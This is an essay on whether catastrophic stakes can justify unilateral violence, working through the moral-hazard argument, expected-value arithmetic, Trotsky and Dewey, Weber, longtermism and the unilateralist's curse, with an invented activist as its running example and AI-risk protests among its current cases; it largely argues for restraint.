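# Can a Good Cause Justify Unilateral Violence?

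## What does the moral-hazard argument say?

According to the moral-hazard argument, people who believe their cause will prevent a catastrophe for humanity or bring about a vastly better world need more restraint than other people, because that belief makes any wrong done for the cause seem minor. The gravest wrong at issue is unilateral violence, meaning force against people or property by a person or group acting on its own judgment, without legal or collective authority. Critics have directed versions of the argument at communists and temperance crusaders, and more recently at people who fear human extinction.

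Ruth, an invented activist, campaigns against a kind of laboratory research that she believes will one day start a pandemic that kills a billion people. A journalist asks how many scientists support her, and she says forty when the number is thirty-one. The lie bothers her a little until she compares it with a billion deaths. A year later the campaign is losing, and Ruth forges a memo in which a laboratory director admits to hiding an accident. She is fairly sure there was an accident, and she thinks one man's reputation matters little against a billion lives anyway. When the forgery fails too, she begins to consider using force.

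Ruth makes the same comparison each time and gets the same answer, since a lie, a forgery and a killing are all tiny next to a billion deaths. Because every wrong passes this test, she can't use it to decide which wrongs are worth committing. The test also weighs her lie against a billion deaths, when at best the lie makes those people's survival very slightly more likely. If the journalist checks the number, the lie may make their survival less likely.

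Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Beside a vast stake, any single wrong looks small.
2. The believer judges whether the stake excuses the wrong, while other people bear the cost.
3. So believers will tend to excuse more than the stake warrants, beginning with minor wrongs.
4. So a world-saving belief should raise the standard of justification that its holder demands before doing wrong for the cause.

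The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (2014) gave a classic statement of the argument's first step in *A Message to the 21st Century*, written for a Toronto degree ceremony in 1994. He argued that people who are convinced an ideal society is within reach must believe that "no price can be too high to pay" for it. They will first try to persuade those who resist, then pass laws against them, then coerce them, and finally resort to terror. In *The Hinge of History*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2021) raised a similar concern about human extinction, crediting the critic Phil Torres. He warned that a fixation on extinction can make every other problem seem almost insignificant and supply a rationale for almost anything that improves the odds of survival. Singer did not suggest that anyone now worried about extinction would countenance atrocities, but he added that Marx had never contemplated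 a regime that would terrorize its people in his name.

Berlin blames the certainty that human problems have one true solution. He thinks this belief is false because liberty conflicts with equality, and justice with mercy. His objection doesn't apply to Ruth, who has no ideal society in mind and only wants a billion people not to die. Singer's worry does apply to her because it depends only on the size of the stake. Basing the moral-hazard argument on the size of the stake therefore makes it more general.

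Step 2 is about who judges. In Quillette's *Moral Zealotry and the Seductive Nature of Evil*, the philosopher Spencer Case retells W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who ignores signs that his ship is rotten, persuades himself that it is sound, and sends it to sea, where everyone aboard drowns. Although the owner was sincere, Clifford held him responsible because he had stifled his doubts instead of earning his belief. Someone in the owner's position needs an outside check. Thomas Young, writing on environmental sabotage, describes one: a person who thinks she may commit sabotage for a cause she values highly must grant others the same permission for theirs. Ruth would have to let the director forge memos about her if he believed firmly enough that his research would prevent the pandemic.

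Step 3 is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could refute it. The idea that minor wrongs come first is somewhat plausible on its face. A columnist writes in Prospect's *The Vatican report provides the most heinous example of moral self-licensing* that people who feel they are on the side of virtue grow blind to their own failings, and that lapses that each seem minor add up. Consistency may add to the pressure, because if Ruth now says that the stake does not excuse deception, she condemns her earlier lie as well. Experiments on moral licensing, the proposed tendency to behave worse after doing or identifying with something good, test a related idea. A study summarized in Faunalytics' *Techniques Of Neutralization In Animal Rights Activists* found members of the Animal Liberation Front justifying crimes by appeal to a higher moral principle.

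The conclusion in step 4 conflicts with the ordinary view that higher stakes permit more, but it corrects for a known bias, as a cook corrects for a kitchen scale that she knows reads light. A believer who knows that people in her position find justifications too easily should trust the justification she has just found less. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that seeming righteous is weak evidence of being right. The larger the bias, the larger the correction should be, but the four steps don't imply that the standard is impossible to meet. Case offers a rough test for whether a person has any standard left: "What wouldn't I do in the service of my favorite cause?"

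### The insurance analogy

The insurance industry coined the term "moral hazard". According to McCaffrey's *The Morals of Moral Hazard* (2016), the standard example was fire insurance. A policyholder might burn down the building to collect the money, or just take less care to prevent a fire. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight broadened the idea to any situation where one person has to live with the results of someone else's decision. Knight's version fits Ruth better than the insurance example does, because she has no contract with anybody.

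Economists have disagreed about whether "moral" belongs in the phrase "moral hazard". Mark Pauly argued in 1968 that insured patients who use more medical care are responding sensibly to a lower price, since the cost of the extra care falls on everyone else who buys the insurance, and he saw no vice in this. Kenneth Arrow replied that a choice can be both rational and wrong, as when Judas profited from his betrayal, and that people may sometimes have reason to impose constraints on themselves. Pauly's point shows that the moral-hazard argument doesn't depend on bad character, since an honest and kind activist has the same skewed incentives. Arrow's remark about self-imposed constraints is close to step 4.

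The analogy with insurance holds best in that other people bear the harm from Ruth's actions. The journalist's readers bear it for her lie, the director for the forgery, and her victims would bear it for any violence. In one respect they are all worse off than an insurance company, which collects premiums and can make the policyholder bear the first part of any loss. They never agreed to cover Ruth and have no way to make her careful. A stricter standard of justification gives her some of the reason to be careful that a deductible gives a policyholder.

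The moral-hazard argument is weaker when activists bear serious risks themselves. Pho reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. Unlike the textbook policyholder, who takes more risks because an insurer will cover the losses, Callender was risking his own health. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee (2023) counts willingness to be seen and to bear the risks of one's convictions as a mark of the conscientious lawbreaker. Many protesters meet that standard by acting openly and going to prison for it.

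Still, an activist's own suffering does not cancel the harm done to others. A hunger striker bears the bodily harm himself, but accepting a long sentence for injuring someone does not make the injured person any better off. Sacrifice can also become part of the excuse. Case cites Heinrich Himmler's speech to the SS, which presented mass murder as a hard task that its perpetrators had nobly borne out of love for their people. This example is extreme, but it shows that people can keenly feel their own suffering in committing a wrong and count it in the wrong's favour. The analogy therefore needs to place the hazard in the share of the harm that falls on people who had no say, however much the activist also suffers.

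### Three claims that people run together

The moral-hazard argument needs only a psychological claim, that believing the stakes are high corrupts judgment. Debates about world-saving beliefs tend to mix this claim with two others. One is the ethical claim that high stakes can justify violence. The other is that people should distrust world-saving beliefs, or leave them unsaid, because they corrupt judgment.

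That claim can be true whether or not the justification claim is. Suppose that activists consider violence on a thousand occasions, that the stakes would justify it on one, and that biased believers think it is justified on fifty, including that one. They are wrong forty-nine times, and they would be wrong fifty times if violence were never justified. The practical case for restraint is nearly the same either way, so someone who rejects violence on principle can agree on restraint with someone who does not.

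The corruption claim applies even when the cause is good. Case's main example is Carrie Nation, who wrecked Kansas saloons in the early twentieth century. Alcoholism had killed her first husband at 29, and through the temperance movement she had heard women describe what drink had done to their marriages. She was right that alcohol did great harm. Case finds her hatred of saloons understandable, even somewhat admirable, but considers her vandalism wrong.

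Proponents of the distrust claim do not always give it the further support it needs. After an alleged attack in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, RealClearMarkets' opinion piece *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) granted that AI safety raises legitimate questions but suggested that their "apocalyptic framing" may have become "dangerous in itself". Tech Policy Press' commentary on the same events, *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes the recommendation stated in its title. Experts interviewed by Combs (2026) in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* instead faulted AI's promoters, and thought that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can itself breed desperation. These claims about the effects of speech may be correct, but they leave open whether AI is in fact dangerous,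 because a true warning can also cause harm.

Readers of Singer's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, used this distinction to criticize it. One wrote that if a view is dangerous rather than false, people should probably discuss it with care, and that a fair assessment would include the harm done by discouraging it. Another objected that the argument proves too much, since anyone could have told the young Singer that his concern for billions of farmed animals might one day be used to excuse genocide, and he would rightly have carried on. I think this objection succeeds against the distrust claim but does little to weaken the moral-hazard argument, under which animal activists would need to show the same restraint but could keep their beliefs.

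### Violence, civil disobedience and acting alone

On a narrow definition, violence is physical force that injures people or is likely to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* points out that this definition is a poor guide to harm, since a lawful strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor vandalism. Property damage is the most disputed case. Those who count it as violence see property as an extension of its owner, or expect attacks on things to lead to attacks on people. Some scholars treat it as a separate category, and others accept that a protest can destroy something minor and relevant to its message and still be non-violent. A broad definition that includes property damage suits the moral-hazard argument, because wrecking a building imposes a loss on someone else, but using that definition does not imply that breaking a window is morally comparable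 to breaking someone's skull.

Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, defined civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or policy. On the standard account, people who practise it also accept the legal consequences, which shows respect for the legal system as a whole. Philosophers use "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive, whether or not it is justified.

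Acting unilaterally means acting on one's own judgment, without authority from the law or a legitimate collective decision. A mob therefore acts unilaterally, however large it is, while a police officer making a lawful arrest does not. Many unilateral acts are nonviolent, such as Edward Snowden's leak of classified surveillance documents and Ruth's lie to the journalist.

### Consequences, constraints and moral uncertainty

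Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on their consequences, either directly or through the rules they follow. A consequentialist can object to Ruth's forgery only because of consequences, which include the director's ruined career, the chance of exposure, the loss of trust in true warnings and the example set for others. A consequentialist who judges by rules would ask what happens if campaigners generally feel free to forge. Either way, the view requires considering far more consequences than Ruth does when she weighs one wrong against a billion deaths.

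A moral constraint is a prohibition, such as the one on killing the innocent, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. One participant in the discussion of Singer's essay said that a person can be committed to preventing atrocities and still have an overriding commitment not to commit one herself, even to prevent a greater one. People who accept constraints can still rank causes by importance, and they are still vulnerable to the hazard. A believer who would never kill an innocent person may come to see fewer and fewer people as innocent. Some philosophers also allow constraints to be broken when the stakes are catastrophic enough, and people who believe they are saving the world believe the stakes are that high.

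Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, not about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of diners who are unsure of the moral status of animals. A diner could know everything about a pig's nervous system and still not know whether eating it is wrong. Ruth might likewise be certain about the pandemic and still be unsure whether it would be permissible to kill one innocent person to save a billion lives, and more evidence about laboratories would not settle that question. If she thinks it even fairly likely that killing would be wrong, she has a reason to hold back, though how to weigh that reason is contested. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill argues that philosophers have been too simplistic in drawing practical lessons from moral uncertainty.

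## Do enormous stakes commit a consequentialist to violence?

Suppose that Ruth judges acts by their consequences alone, so she can't refuse to kill on the grounds that killing is wrong in itself. She has to work out the act's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When the stakes are enormous, it can seem obvious that she should kill.

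In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates the expected deaths from releasing a new AI model. If the release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, it kills 8,000 people on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Häggström was criticizing companies that take such risks, and his remedy was democratic consent, not force. But the same calculation seems to support force. If an act of violence lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so it would be worth doing even if it killed a hundred people.

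Ruth can't escape the problem by refusing to commit violence herself, either, because on her view 8,000 deaths she could have prevented count as heavily as 8,000 she causes. One reader of Singer's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued similarly that failing to act can itself be atrocious, citing the rich nations that did not intervene in the Rwandan genocide.

Most people also accept this kind of reasoning in war. In *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), the exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky made this point to supporters of the Spanish Republic, which was fighting Franco's rebellion. They supported its war effort even though they knew that a modern civil war kills old people, women and children. "Whoever accepts the end: victory over Franco, must accept the means," he wrote.

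One in a million may even be too low. In *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, Haydn Belfield cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of its prospects. Belfield thinks the right policies could reduce the risk by 1 to 10 per cent. If the catastrophe were extinction, removing one per cent of a one-in-six risk would save about 13 million lives in expectation. But Belfield had policies such as arms control in mind, and one person acting alone can't expect to achieve as much as a treaty.

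### The stake multiplies mistakes too

The figure of 8,000 lives assumes that the violence helps. It might instead discredit the cause, or lead the other side to work faster and in secret. Let N be the number of lives at stake and d the size of the change in risk. Suppose that the act lowers the risk by d with probability q, and otherwise raises it by d. It then saves N × d lives with probability q and costs N × d lives with probability 1 − q, so its expected effect is

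N × d × (2q − 1),

less the direct harm.

With N at 8 billion and d at one in a million, N × d is 8,000. If q is 0.4, the expected loss from the act is 1,600 lives, not counting anyone Ruth kills directly. If the stake were ten times larger, the expected loss would be too. So if Ruth is more likely to do harm than good, the size of the stake is as much a reason not to act as the reason to act she has taken it to be.

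If Ruth has no idea whether violence would help or backfire, she might set q at 0.5. The expected saving is then zero, however large the stake, but the direct harm remains, so violence is worse in expectation than doing nothing.

The example also assumes that a failure does only as much harm as a success does good. If a failure would raise the risk three times as much as a success would lower it, q must exceed 0.75 for the act to save lives on average. If q is 0.6, the act would cause 4,800 more deaths on average.

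With equal gains and losses, however, a q of 0.6 favours the act by 1,600 lives. If the act kills one person, Ruth needs a q of only about 0.50006, because one death is small beside 8,000. The reply therefore gives a consequentialist a test that some violence could pass, rather than a moral ban on violence.

Passing that test isn't enough, because a consequentialist has to compare violence with the alternatives as well as with doing nothing. A peaceful campaign with the same d and a q of 0.7 would save 3,200 lives in expectation and kill nobody. Violence would have to do better than that, and it might also ruin the campaign's chances. If q were 0.4, the same peaceful campaign would lead to 1,600 more deaths in expectation, so the multiplication of mistakes is not an objection to violence alone, and peaceful activists also need to ask whether they are making things worse.

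The moral-hazard argument bears on Ruth's estimate of q, the chance that an attack on a laboratory will make pandemics less likely. Nobody can look up this number, so Ruth has to guess, and she wants to act and has already excused a lie and a forgery. If people in her position tend to overestimate q by 0.2, then her estimate of 0.6 should be 0.4, and the expected saving of 1,600 lives becomes an expected loss of 1,600.

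### Trotsky and Dewey

In 1938 Trotsky and the American philosopher John Dewey had an exchange about how anyone could know that violent means would achieve a good end. Dewey had headed the commission that held hearings in Mexico in April 1937 on the Moscow trials and cleared Trotsky of the charges against him (Novack 1965). A few months after the hearings, Trotsky (1937) told a correspondent that he was ready to defend the maxim that the end justifies the means, since no means are good or bad in themselves.

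In an essay published in the magazine *The New International* in June 1938, Trotsky agreed that lying and violence deserve condemnation. But he thought the class society that produces them does too, and he saw no way out of that society "save by revolutionary, that is, violent means". He also rejected the idea that the same act is equally bad whoever commits it. In his view, a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to keep a man in chains is not the moral equal of a slave who uses them to break free.

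Trotsky applied this to his own record. In 1919, during the Russian Civil War, he issued a decree on taking hostage the relatives of commanders who betrayed the revolution. He took full responsibility for the decree and said it had led to hardly any executions. He added that if the revolution had been less generous from the start, it would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives, but he gave no calculation to support that number.

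Dewey (1938) replied in August with *Means and Ends*. He too rejected moral rules based on conscience or eternal truths, and he held that only consequences can justify means. He also accepted Trotsky's principle that a means is permissible if it "really leads to the liberation of mankind". Anyone who took that principle seriously would carefully examine what every proposed means actually does.

Dewey objected that Trotsky had not examined what his means would actually produce. Dewey distinguished two senses of the word "end": the actual results of an act, and the aim a person has in mind, which he called the "end-in-view". A person who lets the aim justify the means, however sincerely, will see no need to check the results. Trotsky wrote that the rules of revolutionary morality are deduced from the laws of social development, above all from the class struggle. Dewey compared this to a doctor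 who deduces the only way to health from a law of biology and then sees no need to study any more patients.

Dewey argued that even if it were a law of history that class struggle drives social change, it wouldn't follow that the change would be a liberation. There are many ways to carry on a class struggle, and we can judge which is best only by their consequences. Dewey did not rule out class struggle as a means. He thought that Trotsky had escaped one kind of absolutism by adopting another, and he suggested that the same habit of deduction might help explain the course of the revolution in the Soviet Union. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* likewise takes Dewey's main complaint to be about the unjustified choice of class struggle, not about means and ends as such.

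In the formula, Trotsky took q to be close to 1 on the basis of a theory. That charge isn't wholly fair, because he did reject some means for their effects. In a passage reprinted by the Trotskyist newspaper Workers Vanguard, he wrote that "not all means are permissible" and ruled out those that divide the workers or replace their faith in themselves with worship of leaders. He had also long opposed assassinations by individual terrorists because he thought they taught the masses to think little of their own power. So although he defended taking hostages, he rejected a good deal of unilateral violence because of its consequences.

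Dewey's criticism still applies to the larger question of whether violent revolution leads to liberation at all, which Trotsky's list of bad means doesn't address. Trotsky might have answered that his law summed up the historical evidence, but Dewey had already granted that history was relevant and objected only to treating the law as settled. Novack says Trotsky meant to write a reply, but other work prevented it.

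Ruth could make the same mistake without any theory of history. After two laboratories ignored her petitions, she might conclude that laboratories respond only to force, and treat that as settled. She would take every further failed petition as confirmation. She would see no reason to look for laboratories that changed their practices after an inspection or a critical newspaper story, or to ask what force had achieved elsewhere.

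### Weber's two ethics

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber described a different failure, in which people know that an act will probably do harm but don't consider themselves responsible for that harm. He distinguished two maxims for conduct. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction, which his translators call an "ethic of ultimate ends", does what she believes is right and leaves the results to God or to the world, while an ethic of responsibility requires a person to answer for the foreseeable results of her actions.

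Weber's example of the ethic of conviction is a syndicalist, a radical trade unionist who hopes to overthrow capitalism through strikes and other direct action. You can show him that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and leave his own class more oppressed, and it will make no impression on him. If things go badly, he will blame the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making people that way. Weber placed the pacifist who follows the Sermon on the Mount under the same ethic, and neither of them decides what to do by considering the consequences.

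A consequentialist belongs on the side of responsibility, so Ruth has to count the foreseeable reactions to what she does. If she attacks a laboratory and the government foreseeably responds by moving the research to a military base where no inspector can go, she can't just blame the government for overreacting. Weber thought such reversals were normal, because the final result of political action regularly bears a paradoxical relation to what people intended. He also gave sincerity little weight, because political enemies are usually just as sincere about their own noble aims.

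Weber held that a politician must resist evil by force or share responsibility for its victory. By that reasoning, an activist who refuses to use violence must answer for that decision too. This fits the formula, in which inaction can be the worse choice when q is above one half. But Weber was speaking of politicians, and whether a private person like Ruth may take up the same responsibility is a separate question.

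### Counting everyone who might ever live

The calculations so far count only people alive today. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, partly because so many people may live in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, on what Häggström calls conservative assumptions, that 10 million billion people could still live on this planet. If we count them, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. With a q of 0.4, an act that changes the risk by one in a million would lead to an expected loss of 2 billion lives, and with a q of 0.6 it would save 2 billion in expectation.

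In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström imagined the head of the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, and nobody knows who he is or where in Germany to find him. A president who took Bostrom's reasoning literally might order a full-scale nuclear attack that would kill everyone in Germany.

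The arithmetic favors the president's attack only if he counts future people. Counting only people alive now, the lunatic threatens 8,000 lives in expectation, while the attack would kill more than 80 million people. If the president also counts Bostrom's future people, the lunatic threatens 10 billion lives in expectation, and the attack seems to save over a hundred times as many people as it kills. The thought experiment is therefore a stronger objection to longtermism than to a consequentialism that considers only the living. But a consequentialist who counts only the living could still justify a good deal of violence, though not killing more than 8,000 people to lower the risk by one in a million.

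Häggström offered a consequentialist objection to the attack, which was that destroying Germany would upset international politics and probably raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million, in which case it would make extinction more likely. But he doubted that a real leader would see this. In the end he preferred to say that some acts are forbidden however much future value is at stake, which is a moral constraint that a strict consequentialist can't accept.

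To illustrate the warning, Singer wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the goal of a thousand-year Reich gave the Nazis one for theirs. He was writing about the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that humanity is living through "the hinge of history", the dangerous period that will decide whether it survives. Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction by means that also benefit people now and in the near future, such as helping them escape poverty and get an education. These may help as much as anything else would if this is the hinge of history, and they are worth doing even if it isn't.

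This advice would keep a consequentialist well away from violence, since attacking people rarely benefits them. It is weakest in claiming that education and poverty relief reduce extinction risk as effectively as more direct measures do. A commenter on the essay found that extremely unlikely and thought that AI safety research would do more. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*, which also carries an essay on the hinge of history, largely agrees with Singer. There is a limited amount of useful direct work on such risks, and not everyone has the talent for it, so for many people the best way to improve the distant future may be to improve the present. If so, the worry that longtermism could justify atrocities may matter little in practice. But this holds only while improving the present also serves the distant future best, and Ruth argues for violence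 in cases where she thinks it does not.

MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that we are not. If he is right, people will have equally important opportunities to protect the future later, so Ruth has less reason to think that everything depends on her acting now.

Avital Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, defends longtermism more directly. She says that any autocrat could claim to be acting for future generations, just as he could for any other ideal. Longtermists tend to dislike causing harm, and many donate to charity or avoid eating meat. They have also written at length about the danger of letting a tiny probability of a huge benefit determine what they do, and their organizations publish advice against causing harm for a good cause. Balwit adds that Häggström supports longtermism and resents how critics have used his thought experiment.

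Balwit's point about character is the weakest, since the moral-hazard argument doesn't depend on believers being cruel. The written warnings are better evidence, because a movement that discusses a temptation openly has a better chance of resisting it. Balwit also says that if longtermism seems to recommend acts that would damage the long-term future, the critic must be using an overly simple version of it. That is correct, and it answers the example of the attack on Germany, but it doesn't address violence that really would improve the long-term future.

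Commenters on Singer's essay also questioned his choice of comparison. One wrote that longtermism might belong with the utopian ideologies that people have abused, but it might equally belong with the movements that extended moral concern to people whom others had ignored. A critic who compares it only with the first group assumes the answer. This is a good objection to using Singer's examples to predict what longtermists will do. It doesn't change the arithmetic, because anyone who counts 10 million billion future lives will get very large numbers whichever group longtermism belongs with.

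Some philosophers doubt that anyone should trust such numbers, and compare the calculations to Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of infinite happiness is supposed to outweigh everything else. Häggström notes that Bostrom also made larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies or that people come to exist as computer programs. On some of these, even a one in 10^30 chance of catastrophe amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. A person who took the calculations literally could therefore hardly justify going out, but she couldn't safely stay home either, since that might also set off a catastrophe.

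Häggström gives great weight to the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk, but he doesn't treat that calculation as decisive. He now regards longtermism as a detour in arguing for action on AI, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough. For Ruth, this suggests that a tiny probability multiplied by a huge stake is too unreliable a basis for killing someone. Belfield, in defending longtermism, argues that the probabilities are not tiny, which partly removes this reason for restraint. A consequentialist who agreed with him, and who thought she personally could noticeably change the risk, would have no Pascalian reason to set her calculation aside.

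### Naive and sophisticated consequentialism

Consequentialists often say that people who reach violent conclusions have been naive, and they use "naive" for two mistakes. One is to leave out consequences that are indirect or hard to see. In a standard example, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the patient's organs to save five others. The naive surgeon counts one death against five and forgets that people will stop going to hospitals where this happens. Ruth would be naive in the same way if she counted the laboratory she damaged and forgot about the public's reaction.

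The other mistake is to use consequentialism as a method for making decisions, so that Ruth tries to work out the best act every time she has a choice. A sophisticated consequentialist still judges acts by their consequences but doesn't always decide by calculating them. She adopts the habits and motives that will lead her to do the most good over her life, and these may include a firm refusal to kill, lie or steal.

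If Ruth avoids the first mistake, her sum will be more accurate and will often count against violence, but it could still come out either way. If she avoids the second, she will be evaluating a habit instead of a single act. In the earlier example, believers consider violence on a thousand occasions and think it justified on fifty, when it is really justified on one. Suppose that each correct decision to act saves 1,600 lives and each mistaken one loses 1,600. People who habitually act whenever their sums favour it will save 1,600 lives once and lose 1,600 lives forty-nine times, a net loss of 76,800. People who never consider violence an option will miss the one good opportunity but avoid the forty-nine losses, so theirs is the better habit by the consequentialist's own standard.

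Häggström similarly argues that a standard of risk that looks tolerable for one decision can be disastrous as a policy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If a company accepted a 2 per cent risk for one new model, it would presumably do the same for the next, and so would its competitors. After about 35 such releases, extinction would be more likely than not.

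The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 led to a public argument about how firmly a consequentialist can oppose breaking moral rules for the greater good. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give his fortune away, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. MacAskill, who had once encouraged him to earn money in order to donate it, wrote while the facts were still unclear that "a clear-thinking EA [effective altruist] should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". An essay from the Prindle Institute questioned his grounds for saying so. A common answer is that people who break moral rules for the greater good usually get found out and damage their cause. The essay objects that the harm then lies in how others react, so a person who is confident of keeping a secret will conclude that she may go ahead.

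The objection works against anyone whose only reason for restraint is the risk of exposure, but Ruth has other reasons. A secret attack would hurt its victims as much as a public one. Secrecy also wouldn't make her estimate of q more accurate, and may well make it less accurate, because she wouldn't hear from friends and critics who might have told her she was wrong. A sophisticated consequentialist would therefore want her refusal to use violence to hold even when she could act in secret, and perhaps to be firmest then.

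A sophisticated consequentialist who trains herself to refuse to kill does not thereby accept a moral constraint, though an observer might never be able to tell the difference. Suppose that killing one innocent person really would save 8,000 others. If she refused, she would have to admit that killing would have been the right act and that her training led her to do something wrong. She could defend the training only by saying that without it she would probably have done worse on other occasions.

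## How does uncertainty bear on acting alone?

Ruth is probably not the only person who fears the laboratory and could attack it. Suppose twenty people could, each has privately estimated what an attack would achieve, and all care only about saving lives. If nineteen decide against attacking and one decides in favour, the attack goes ahead. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic of the twenty estimates, which is probably too high.

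When any one of several agents can act alone, the one who acts is likely to be whoever most overestimates the value of acting. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overrated the item and so pays too much for it.

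### How the curse grows with numbers

In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error, and each agent acts if her estimate is above zero. Suppose that the true value is −1, so the act does harm, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent then acts only if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of N agents acts is

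1 − 0.84^N,

which is 58 per cent for five agents and 97 per cent for twenty.

A larger group is more likely to include somebody who makes a large mistake, even though none of its members is more careless than the single agent. Among twenty agents, the highest estimate averages about +0.9, so the person who acts will usually sincerely believe she is doing good. In the model, estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If believers also lean towards acting, as the moral-hazard argument implies, the true figures will be worse.

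In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he resolved to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are surer that Thomas Austin was wrong to introduce a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them but had not.

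The calculation assumes the agents make independent errors. Twenty activists who have read the same three reports tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them raises the danger less than the formula implies. But their agreement is also less reassuring than that of twenty people who reached their views separately.

### Deliberation and deference

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to follow it, the simplest being for everyone who could act to share their evidence and talk. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at a conference the next February. People considering violence can't easily do this, because the need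 for secrecy cuts them off from critics.

Ruth could instead correct her estimate without talking to anyone, as a sensible bidder lowers her bid. She would ask what the attack is probably worth if she is the most optimistic person who could carry it out. In one version of the model, four agents do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1. If the five agents in the earlier example used that threshold, the chance that at least one of them would do the harmful act would fall from 58 to 11 per cent. If the act's true value were +1, at least one of them would still do it 97 per cent of the time.

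*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only people who naively act on their own estimates. Suppose that an attack is equally likely to help or to backfire, and that Ruth and four others each have evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time. If the others act whenever their own evidence is favourable, Ruth's choice matters only when all four have held back because their evidence was unfavourable. Even if her own evidence is favourable, one favourable result against four unfavourable ones leaves a chance of less than 4 per cent that the attack would help, so she should hold back too.

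But if everyone reasons this way and always holds back, Ruth can learn nothing about their evidence from their restraint. The post's solution is for each person with favourable evidence to act only some of the time, about 15 per cent in a group of fifteen. By its formula, someone in that group would still carry out a harmful attack about 43 per cent of the time. A majority vote would approve one less than 2 per cent of the time, so even perfectly rational people do much better by deciding together.

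Ruth can also learn less from other people's inaction than the model implies. Most people who could attack a laboratory don't, because they fear prison, think violence is wrong or have never considered attacking one. Their inaction shows little about whether an attack would prevent a pandemic.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people defer to the group in what they do but keep their own beliefs ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Any rule that gives the decision to one person or procedure would work, even letting the tallest person decide. More practical rules are to obey existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the example with five agents, a majority would approve the harmful act only 3 per cent of the time.

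If only people able to act may vote on whether to act, the result will be biased towards acting, because some opponents will never have acquired the means. A poll of people ready to attack laboratories would be extremely biased in this way. There is also a moral case for giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, including the laboratory's staff.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument but points out that institutions often make individual mistakes harmless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. By the same reasoning, Ruth could send a regulator a mistaken complaint without doing much damage, since an inspector would check it. If she carried out an attack, there would be no later stage at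 which someone else could catch her mistake.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and badly regulated fields. One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary projects. Ruth may therefore be right that the normal checks on her opponents are weak. That would give her a reason to demand better checks, but it wouldn't make her own estimate more reliable.

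### Dissenters who were right

A principle of conformity would also have stopped people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with his security clearance presumably opposed leaking them, so if he had followed an imagined vote among his colleagues, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, adds Galileo, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman to the list. It argues that loyalty and fear of punishment already restrain people so much that a further principle would mostly hold back progress.

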